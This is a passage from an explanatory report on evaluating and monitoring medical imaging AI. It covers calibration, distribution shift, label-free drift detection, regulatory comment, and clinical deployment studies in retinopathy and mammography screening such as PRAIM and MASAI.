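A temperature below 1 moves z further from zero without changing the answer, so the errors stay the same and confidence rises on every answer, correct or incorrect. Because all four temperatures were below 1, confidence on errors in the Boston images was certain to rise in all four cases. Temperatures above 1 would have lowered it in all four.

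Average confidence on errors is also a poor target. Its lowest possible value is 50%, which a model reaches by predicting 50% for everyone. A model can also lower it by making more mistakes. For example, ten errors at 90% confidence average 90%, but adding 30 more at 60% lowers the average to 67.5%. The measure is improper, as the *Lancet Digital Health* guidance on performance measures uses the term.

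The Brier score, the proper score in the table, supports a milder conclusion. It got slightly worse in three cases and didn't change in the fourth, with overlapping intervals throughout. The temperature fitted on Stanford data did not help on Boston data and may have done a little harm.

The temperatures probably reflect how the researchers fitted them. They used the same 202 CheXpert images to choose the best version of each network, fit its temperature and report its AUC. A network chosen for doing well on those images will tend to look more accurate on them than it really is, so its confidence will look too low and the fitted temperature will come out below 1.

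There is still a danger that wrong predictions will escape review, and a count of confident errors at a fixed cut-off would show it more directly than an average over all errors. Suppose a clinic sends every case below 90% confidence to a radiologist. A temperature of 0.746 raises a confidence of 84% to 90%, so the radiologist would no longer see cases between 84% and 90%, including the wrong ones. In the same study's review of confident predictions, DenseNet's pneumothorax calls at 90% confidence or above included 18 correct ones and 8 false alarms.

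Zhang and colleagues also report that DenseNet had the higher AUC for pneumothorax on CheXpert, but ResNet had the higher AUC in Boston. The intervals overlap at both hospitals, and widely on CheXpert (0.872 to 0.989 for DenseNet, 0.809 to 0.989 for ResNet), where 3.5% prevalence in 202 images means about seven patients with the condition. Because both networks read the same images, a paired test could still show a difference, but they report none. They call the reversal robust because it recurs in patients who also had other conditions, but those patients make up 92% of the Boston images, so this nearly repeats the original test. In the other 8%, DenseNet again had the higher AUC.

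Heat maps of the regions that influenced each network offer a possible explanation. DenseNet relied on the upper right of the lungs in 15 of the 18 correct confident cases and in all eight false alarms. Zhang and colleagues, who call this evidence suggestive, propose that DenseNet had learned where pneumothorax tends to occur at Stanford, perhaps because doctors there often insert catheters on that side.

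The pneumothorax results also show that ECE can improve while discrimination worsens. ResNet's ECE improved from 0.080 on CheXpert to 0.022 in Boston, while its AUC fell by eight points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to the higher prevalence in Boston, which happened to offset the network's underconfidence. Sampling noise in the small CheXpert sample may also have inflated the 0.080 figure.

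### When accuracy does carry over

At least for accuracy, there is strong evidence that performance on familiar data predicts performance on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared the two for many models, on tasks that included everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. When each model's accuracy on shifted data was plotted against its accuracy on familiar data, after a standard rescaling of the percentages, the points for each task usually lay close to a straight line. Models lost accuracy under the shift, but those that were more accurate on familiar data generally remained more accurate.

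This conflicts less with the medical results than it seems to. Their models ranged from very weak to very strong, and order is easy to preserve over such a range, but a hospital usually chooses between a few good models. If each model's accuracy after a shift equals its original accuracy minus a fixed loss, give or take about two percentage points, two models that start ten points apart will almost never change places, while two that start one point apart will do so more than a third of the time. MVC-Bench also ranked methods by calibration, and a model can keep its accuracy rank while its probabilities become poorly calibrated.

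Miller and colleagues also found that the relation was weaker for some kinds of artificial image damage and for the WILDS tissue slides, where the shift is between hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) reports real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data, and argues that earlier studies could miss such cases because of the models they chose to compare. This can happen when a feature predicts the answer at one site but misleads at another, so models that rely on it more score better at the first site and worse at the second. If the heat maps are right, DenseNet's reliance on the upper right lung would be an example.

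A purchaser can therefore reasonably use benchmark accuracy to rule out weak candidates, but can't safely use it to choose between two that are a point apart. Testing both on a few hundred labelled images from the purchaser's own patients may not be enough to decide either, as the earlier 500-image example showed.

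## Monitoring a deployed system when labels are late or missing

A system that passed its tests can get worse after a hospital installs it, as cameras age, software changes and different patients arrive. The hospital may not be able to detect this by recalculating sensitivity, calibration and net benefit every week, because these measures compare the model's output with a confirmed diagnosis, or *label*, which in routine care may arrive months later or never.

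### Late labels and missing labels

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people a week and waits three months for confirmed diagnoses. If its camera deteriorates as in the earlier example, sensitivity falls from 85% to 70% and the clinic misses 30 more cases each week. By the time the first labels from the faulty camera arrive, the clinic has missed about 390 extra cases.

A late label may also describe a patient whose condition has changed. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates how well the heart pumps from X-ray films of its arteries. Researchers checked its estimates for 207 patients against ultrasound scans done within seven days of the X-ray, and the model did worse when the scan came more than two days later. Some of the apparent errors may reflect real changes in the heart.

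Missing labels cause a bias that waiting doesn't remove. In the retinopathy example, the clinic flags 330 of 1,000 people and sends them to a specialist, who determines whether each has retinopathy. Suppose one in ten of the other 670 also sees a specialist, for an unrelated reason.

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and diagnosed | 170 | 160 |
| Not flagged, but diagnosed anyway | 3 | 64 |
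| Not flagged and never diagnosed | 27 | 576 |

Among the people with a diagnosis, sensitivity is 170 of 173, or 98%, although the true figure is 85%. Specificity is 64 of 224, or 29%, although the true figure is 80%. Statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*. The positive predictive value is still correct because it is calculated only from flagged people.

If only flagged people are diagnosed, measured sensitivity is 100% however many cases the system misses. With the poorer camera, the specialist would confirm 140 cases among 300 flagged people, and the clinic would again calculate 100%.

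The clinic can correct the bias if the 67 extra people are a random tenth of those it didn't flag. It counts each of them ten times, so the three missed cases among them become 30, and the estimated sensitivity is 85%. Because that estimate depends on only three patients, its uncertainty interval runs from roughly 67% to 94%. People who see a specialist are also rarely a random sample. If they came in because of blurred vision, more of them will be ill than in the unflagged group as a whole, and the corrected figure will be too low.

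### The population stability index

Lenders have a similar problem, since they learn only after months or years whether a borrower repays. The *population stability index* (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, avoids labels by comparing the spread of scores now with the spread at the start:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of people in score bin i at the start and qᵢ is the share now. No term can be negative, so changes in different bins can't cancel.

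Suppose the shares in three bins move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. The first bin contributes 0.10 × ln(50/40), or 0.022, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes 0.041. The total is about 0.06, which is below the usual alarm threshold of 0.1. But if the third bin holds the people the clinic refers, referrals have risen by half, from 200 to 300 per 1,000, without triggering an alarm.

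The 0.1 threshold is a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on how many patients the clinic sees. With ten equal bins and 100 patients a week, chance alone produces an average index of nearly 0.1, so the alarm would go off in more than a third of weeks even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 patients a week, the average from chance is about 0.001.

The four invented hospitals from the discussion of distribution shift illustrate a more basic weakness. Their scores fall into the same three bands as before, and sensitivity at the original clinic was 85%.

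| | Rarer disease | More borderline patients | Poorer camera | Mild disease counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 88% | 70% | 70% |

Only the hospital where sensitivity rose would get an alarm. The poorer camera moves 3% of patients from the top band to the bottom, so the index barely changes. With 1,000 patients, a significance test would probably detect this change, because chance alone gives an index of about 0.002, but the fixed threshold of 0.1 would miss it.

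The index is exactly zero in the last column, where only the definition of disease changed. The formula doesn't use diagnoses, so the index is zero whenever the link between image and disease changes but the scores don't, regardless of the bins or alarm level.

### Detectors that compare images

A detector that works on the images themselves might catch changes that don't affect the scores. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), using 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 in a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They compared three detectors that need no labels. The first uses a network that compresses each image into 512 numbers, the second uses the diagnostic model's predictions for 14 findings, and the third combines the two. Each applies a statistical test of whether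 an earlier and a later batch could come from the same distribution.

When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the model's average AUC over the 14 findings hardly changed, but the combined detector detected a shift in the data after a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to notice drift, meaning a change over time in the incoming data. Their result also implies that drift is a poor guide to performance, since the alarm went off while AUC was stable. But an average over 14 older findings can't show how well the model handled a new disease, and the software that extracted the labels from radiologists' reports may work differently on new kinds of report.

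Drift and loss of performance occurred together in another study, *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, which describes a model that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays. AUC fell in every test set with a sudden change of equipment manufacturer, patient age or hospital department. The drift test gave its strongest signal for a new manufacturer and barely detected a switch to the emergency department. So a drift alarm only sometimes means worse diagnoses, and the hospital has to check whether they have worsened.

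Kore and colleagues also created artificial drifts by adding patients of one kind to batches of 4,000 images. The combined detector picked up the drift when a batch had 5% more patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took 30% more. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they worry that such a detector would protect some groups better than others.

When the researchers replaced 40% of a 4,000-image batch with images of men, the detector gave a p-value below 0.05, but with batches of 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1, however many men they added. A clinic that takes 1,000 photographs a week would need a month to collect 4,000. If about half its patients had previously been men, a count in the appointment records would have revealed the same change within the first hundred or so patients. Image detectors are therefore more useful for changes that nobody records,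 such as a dirty lens or a new compression setting.

### Estimating performance from confidence

If a model's probabilities are right, a hospital can calculate the model's expected performance without any labels. The sum of the probabilities for the people it flags is the expected number of cases found, and the sum for everyone else is the expected number missed. At the original retinopathy clinic, with corrected probabilities, these sums are 170 and 30, so the estimated sensitivity is 85%, which is correct.

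The method is also correct for the hospital with more borderline patients, where it gives 88%, because each probability there is still right. It fails at the other three. At the hospital with the poorer camera, the estimate is 82% but the true figure is 70%. At the one that counts mild disease, the estimate stays at 85% but the true figure is 70%. At the one where disease is rarer, the estimate drops to 75% although sensitivity hasn't changed. An overconfident model gives high probabilities to its wrong predictions, so the estimate is least reliable when the model performs badly, which is when the hospital most needs it.

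Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, try to reduce these errors. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts the model's confidence separately for each class, using labelled images from the original setting, and averages several confidence scores. They tested it on 6,572 combinations of task and shift, covering classification and the outlining of organs and lesions. The classification tests used everyday pictures with 95 kinds of artificial damage and skin photographs from seven other collections. The average gaps between estimated and true performance, in percentage points, were:

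| Classification metric | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 27.3 | 24.1 |

MOVAL improves on earlier methods throughout, but its error is five times as large for sensitivity as for accuracy. With a typical error of 16 points, an estimated sensitivity of 90% is of little use for checking whether a system meets a required 85%. These averages cover tasks with 7 to 100 classes, many of them rare, so the error might be smaller for a yes-or-no screening system. On a ten-class task, the error for sensitivity was 9.5 points, still too large for that check.

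Li and colleagues assume that the definition of disease and the patient population stay the same, and they prefer prevalence to stay the same too. They acknowledge that without such assumptions, nobody can determine performance from unlabelled data. The retinopathy example shows why, since the original clinic and the one that counts mild cases as disease have identical images and scores but different sensitivities. Their method handles changed prevalence better than earlier methods, but still not well. When they tested on only the two rarest classes of the ten-class task, adjusting each class separately cut the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 points to 21.7.

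### Completed jobs and clinicians' ratings

Some useful measures, such as the share of jobs a system completes, don't involve predictions. PACS-AI is an open-source platform that runs imaging models inside a hospital's own picture archive, and six Canadian institutions have installed it. Its developers report results from the Montreal Heart Institute, where three models analyse films of the heart's arteries. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform created 607 jobs from 413 examinations and completed 515 of them (84.8%).

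In all 92 failures, the examination contained no series of the type the model needed, so the platform rejected the job before the model ran. Rejecting an unsuitable film is correct behaviour, so the 15% isn't an error rate, but it does limit what the system can deliver. If a model were right on 90% of completed jobs, clinicians would get a right answer for only 76% of all jobs. A test set of only suitable films wouldn't show this difference. The completion rate is available the same day, and a sudden fall could mean that a scanner update has renamed the series.

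A completed job can still give a wrong answer, so hospitals also track how often clinicians override the model. This override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because it may fall when the model improves or when busy clinicians stop checking.

PACS-AI collects clinician ratings, which have the same difficulty. Over 13 weeks in Montreal, clinicians gave 638 ratings, 78.1% of them positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 reported a missed finding and 33 disagreed with a measurement, but 38 concerned unclear text or slow results. The ratings covered 14.9% of the reports, so the approval rate for all reports could be anywhere from 12%, if clinicians would have rejected every unrated report, to 97%, if they would have approved every one. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look more often at flagged cases and at those where they disagree with the model, so the rate is not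 an unbiased estimate of accuracy. They also report that approval rose over the period, but this could be because clinicians changed which reports they chose to rate.

The developers also found that different versions of PyTorch, the software library that runs the models, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. They now supply ten reference examinations with each model, and each hospital checks that the model gives the expected predictions on them before using it. Hospitals can repeat this check after every update without new labels, but it can't detect a change in the patients.

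### False alarms, delay and what to do next

A researcher can score a drift detector by whether it separates changed batches from unchanged ones, or by its p-value for a drift of known size. But someone running a clinic needs to know how many false alarms to expect each month and how long a real problem will go unnoticed.

The two trade off against each other. Suppose a hospital tests for drift once a day, and a particular drift has a 30% chance of setting off the alarm on any one day when the alarm level is p < 0.05. If the test statistic follows a bell curve and the days are independent, a stricter level has this effect:

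| Alarm level | False alarms when nothing has changed | Average wait for this drift |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 1.5 a month | about 3 days |
| p < 0.0027 | 1 a year | about 3 weeks |

At the first level, a hospital with two real drifts a year would also get about 18 false alarms, so nine in ten alarms would be false. Ten separate monitors at that level would produce about 15 false alarms a month, and staff would probably stop responding.

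Factories have long handled this trade-off with statistical process control, which tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves set limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies it to medical images in a simulation of 60 days with 100 images a day. This is closer to how a clinic receives images than comparing two fixed batches. However, the simulated chest X-ray drifts were large, such as a switch from adults to children. A slow loss of focus would be harder to detect.

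Monitoring also requires a rule for what to do after an alarm. Kore and colleagues call for hospitals to have guidance on how to respond, and suggest that an alarm should trigger a new evaluation with labels. Under PACS-AI's rule for fairness measures, if a model breaches a limit, the hospital runs it in *silent mode*, where it processes live cases without showing clinicians the results, and returns to an earlier version if the problem persists. Li and colleagues recommend manual review or extra labels when estimated performance falls below the required level, when different confidence scores disagree, or when prevalence seems to have changed.

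All these recommendations depend on labels, but the clinic may need only a modest number if it chooses patients at random. In the retinopathy example, 4.5% of unflagged people are ill with the original camera and 8.6% with the poorer one. Suppose experts examine 100 random unflagged people a week, and the clinic investigates if they find 26 or more cases in four weeks. With the original camera, the count would reach 26 by chance about 4% of the time, compared with more than 90% of the time with the poorer one. The clinic pays for 400 expert readings, but they measure missed disease directly, which none of the label-free methods does.

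The makeup of the labeled sample also has to match that of the current patients. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women each month. Suppose the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so its measured error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients change to 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but a sample with the old proportions still gives 9.2%. A drift detector can help by prompting the hospital to change the sample.

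### The FDA's request for comment

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how manufacturers, hospitals and others measure the performance of AI devices in use. It asked which metrics they track, where they get the data, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance declines. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale. It noted that many devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The request set no requirements.

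The FDA's unfinished draft guidance on AI devices also covers monitoring after deployment, MedTech Dive reported. So does the agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. Manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which they build a device, as well as their own model, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That would matter when another company supplies the foundation model and can update it. The comment period runs until 19 October 2026, and there have been more than 500 responses, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's (RAPS's) *GenAI*. The FDA counts drafting guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, Taylor reports.

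Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. For a device whose errors show up quickly, this could bring useful products to patients sooner. For a screening system, the errors that matter most are missed cases, and those patients go home without a diagnosis. Accepting more uncertainty before approval would be hard to defend for such a system unless the manufacturer or the hospital also had to pay for regular expert examination of people the system had cleared.

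## From model metrics to clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes

A retinopathy system helps a patient only if staff take a usable photograph and follow up the result, and the patient goes to the specialist's clinic. A model's sensitivity, calibration and referral curve don't measure whether these steps happen.

### From a correct prediction to a treated patient

Suppose a system screens photographs of 200 people who have referable disease. It rejects the photographs of 40 people and flags 144 of the other 160, so its sensitivity is 90% on the photographs it accepts. If 70% of the flagged people see a specialist, and half of the people with rejected photographs reach one through an examination at another clinic, then about 121 of the 200 people, or 60%, see a specialist.

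Raising the sensitivity to 95% would bring in about six more people, while raising attendance among flagged people from 70% to 80% would bring in about 14 more without changing the model.

Photographs taken in ordinary clinics can be much worse than those in a test set. MDedge describes a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the photographs in primary care. Inexperienced staff also took the photographs in the IDx-DR trial, but far fewer patients had unusable ones, which training and repeated attempts may explain.

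Even when the model's accuracy stays the same, the result also depends on how far staff trust the system. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly. Suppose a radiologist and a system each find 85 of 100 cancers, and 75 of these are the same ones. If the radiologist accepts every correct alert and keeps all their own findings, together they will find 95. If the radiologist replaces their own answers with the system's, or ignores the system entirely, the total stays at 85.

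### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's retinopathy system. Before they had the system, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. Most felt they could recognize retinopathy but not grade its severity. The system could give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

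Google's developers had trained the system on high-quality images and set it to reject any image below a certain quality. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a picture in which they could see no disease, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse described a morning when a slow connection limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

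The share of patients with a rejected image can be higher than the share of images rejected. If each patient has one image per eye and the system rejects 20% of images, between 20% and 40% of patients will have at least one rejected, depending on how often both of a patient's images are rejected.

A strict quality limit makes the system look better on the images it keeps. These figures are invented, for 1,000 patients of whom 10% have referable disease:

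| | Strict limit | Lenient limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to another clinic | 200 | 40 |
| Patients who get a result | 800 | 960 |
| Wrong results | 40 | 60 |
| Accuracy on kept images | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Diseased patients never examined, if half of those sent away don't go | 10 | 2 |

The strict limit prevents 20 wrong results but sends 160 more people on an extra journey, eight for each error it prevents. It also leaves eight more diseased people unexamined. If fewer than eight of the 20 prevented errors would have been missed cases, the strict limit leaves more disease undetected despite its higher accuracy. In a simulated referral curve, a rejected image takes up a little of an expert's time, but in Thailand the patient had to make a second trip.

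*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, a prospective study in Thailand, found that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred because of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. A hospital planning its appointments needs the referral rate, which it couldn't work out from the accuracy.

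### Decision referral in mammography

Breast screening is further along, and in some programmes a model's score already determines how radiologists read a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each one. Doubtful cases go to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Screening finds cancer in roughly six women per 1,000, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images.

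Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed *decision referral* in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). The model gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. It classifies examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and it refers the rest to a radiologist, who decides. Vara, the Berlin company that developed the model, funded the study and employed several of the researchers, including Leibig, who had also led the 2017 study of dropout and retinal photographs.

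They tested the idea on stored examinations from the German programme. The results below come from two sites that had supplied no training data. They cover 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match a real screening population.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared as normal by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
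| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, more cleared and fewer alerts | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, fewer cleared and more alerts | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but using it to decide only the cases where its confidence was high improved both. A benchmark that compared the model with radiologists on every image would have misled a buyer about its value. The last two rows show how much the results depend on the thresholds, which a screening programme can choose to suit its priorities.

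This was a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every confident prediction, right or wrong. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so at least one radiologist had spotted each of them. One radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that two readers found, and the study can't show whether the model would catch cancers that both had missed.

### PRAIM: radiologists chose when to use it

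In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on the use of decision referral at 12 German screening sites. Their study, PRAIM, covered 119 radiologists and 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination. Vara's software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist called one of the 1.5% it rated most suspicious unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change or keep the decision. Showing the alert only after the radiologist's first reading limits automation bias.

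PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used it. Radiologists could see the normal tags before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the new viewer and then returned to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had a better zoom and made consensus meetings easier. As a result, 59% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53% in the control group.

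The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated each examination's chance of being in the AI group, based on who read it and whether it had a normal tag, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
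| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and its recall rate was 2.5% lower (from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). The conclusion about recalls depends heavily on the adjustment, because the unadjusted rate was 16% higher in the AI group. This was probably because the radiologists who used the software most also recalled more women in general. The surplus of normal-tagged examinations can't explain the higher rate, since it should have lowered it.

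The adjustment for risk may be incomplete, because it used the normal tag but not the score. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough for the safety net. Adjusting for the readers may have removed some of this difference. A placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, gave a difference of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to +11.6%). This is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to include a bias half the size of the reported effect.

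Some of PRAIM's evidence about the score comes from the AI group alone. Radiologists in that group saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. They also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had a normal tag and found 20 cancers, about 95 recalls per cancer. The score clearly separated women at high and low risk, and the radiologists overrode some of both the alerts and the normal tags.

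Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is certain only for those the other radiologist also missed, since one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to a consensus meeting. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were for real cancers. Finding out requires two to three years of follow-up, as does counting *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings after a clear result. The 2025 paper has no interval cancer results.

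PRAIM didn't measure a reduction in workload either. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, but normal-tagged examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and the study had no timings for the control group. No site in the study left normal-tagged examinations unread, but in a hypothetical analysis that assumed this, readings fell by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group.

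A higher detection rate may not benefit patients. About 60% of the extra cancers found (one per 1,000 women) were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, and finding them (overdiagnosis) leads to unnecessary treatment. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, with an interval that includes zero.

### MASAI: the score decides who gets a second reader

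The Swedish MASAI trial gives stronger evidence because it assigned women to groups at random. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score as they read, and for scores of 8 or more they could switch on marks around suspicious areas. The software labelled roughly the top 1% of examinations "extra-high risk", and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

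This rule sends the most suspicious examinations to a second reader, whereas a referral curve sends the most uncertain ones to an expert. When cancer is this rare, ranking by suspicion and ranking by uncertainty give almost the same order, because uncertainty rises with risk until risk reaches 50%. Even in the extra-high-risk group, screening found cancer in at most 38.9% of examinations, since radiologists recalled only that share.

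*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers over two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
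| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancer detection was 29% higher in the AI group (95% interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings. The 83 extra recalls included 76 extra cancers, which is a net benefit under almost any weighting of missed cases against false alarms, unless many of those cancers were harmless.

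The interval cancer result is less clear. The trial's designers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its criterion. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but the trial didn't establish a reduction.

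Sensitivity here means the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The reported rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Randomization should have made the groups alike, so apart from chance, most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light later, for instance at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer earlier may help the patient, but finding one that would never have come to light is overdiagnosis. Both raise the measured sensitivity. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ did not increase, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

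Better reading may also have limited power to prevent interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no visible sign of the disease in 69%. MASAI's AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the control group (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48). The trial reported these differences only descriptively, however, and none of these figures measures deaths from breast cancer.

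### The score and the rest of the workflow

Because MASAI was randomized, its higher detection rate can be credited to AI-supported reading as a whole. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks, the recall instruction or the radiologists' knowledge that they were using AI. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score to create what they call a "beneficial bias", so its influence was part of the treatment. A high score was meant to make radiologists look harder, and a low one to discourage unnecessary recalls. Radiologists nevertheless declined to recall about 400 of the 655 women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the recall instruction.

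The reduction in workload follows almost entirely from the reading rule. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so nearly all the others had one reader instead of two. Giving a second reader to a random 7.2% would have saved about as much work. The score might make it possible to save this work without missing more cancers, but measuring that contribution would require another group of women whose mammograms one radiologist read without AI. The 44% reduction is in the number of readings rather than hours, and each reading may take longer when there are scores and marks to check.

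The saving also depended on the local distribution of scores. The manufacturer had calibrated the software to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group. If 10% of the Swedish examinations had scored 10, radiologists would have had to do about 1,500 more readings.

Other workflows have produced smaller gains. A Swedish study of 55,581 women added AI to a single radiologist's reading, and a Hungarian study of 15,953 women added it to double reading. Both found 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading without AI. Hernström and colleagues, who describe the two studies, suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software or from letting radiologists see the AI's results as they read. Comparing the studies can't separate the effects of these two differences.

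### Trials that outlast the software

Developers can reasonably object that trials like this take too long. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. It tested Transpara 1.7, and the manufacturer has since released version 2.1. A health service that always waited for trial results would be buying either software that was several years old or a newer version untested in a trial.

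How much this matters depends on what changed between versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the two versions on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the older one, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0%. Under MASAI's rule, more of the cancers that radiologists can already see would get a second reader. There is no sign that the newer version would do better on the interval cancers they miss, which were the trial's main outcome.

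A *silent trial*, which runs the new version on current patients without showing clinicians its output, is a faster check. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes one for Google's mammography system. On 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS services, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. (Both figures are low, probably because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared well after the screening.) The researchers then ran the system silently on 9,266 cases at 12 sites and found a distribution shift that required resetting the threshold. They learned this before the system affected any patient's care, and with less than a tenth as many women as MASAI.

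A silent trial can't measure how radiologists respond to an alert or whether women attend when recalled. A staged roll-out can measure both, if the service starts with two radiologists reading every mammogram and removes one only after the results hold up. PRAIM resembled the first stage, and it covered new versions of the software because Vara updated the AI models three times during the study. But its radiologists chose when to use the system, which made the results hard to interpret. A service could avoid that problem by randomising the order in which its clinics start, so that those still waiting act as a control group.

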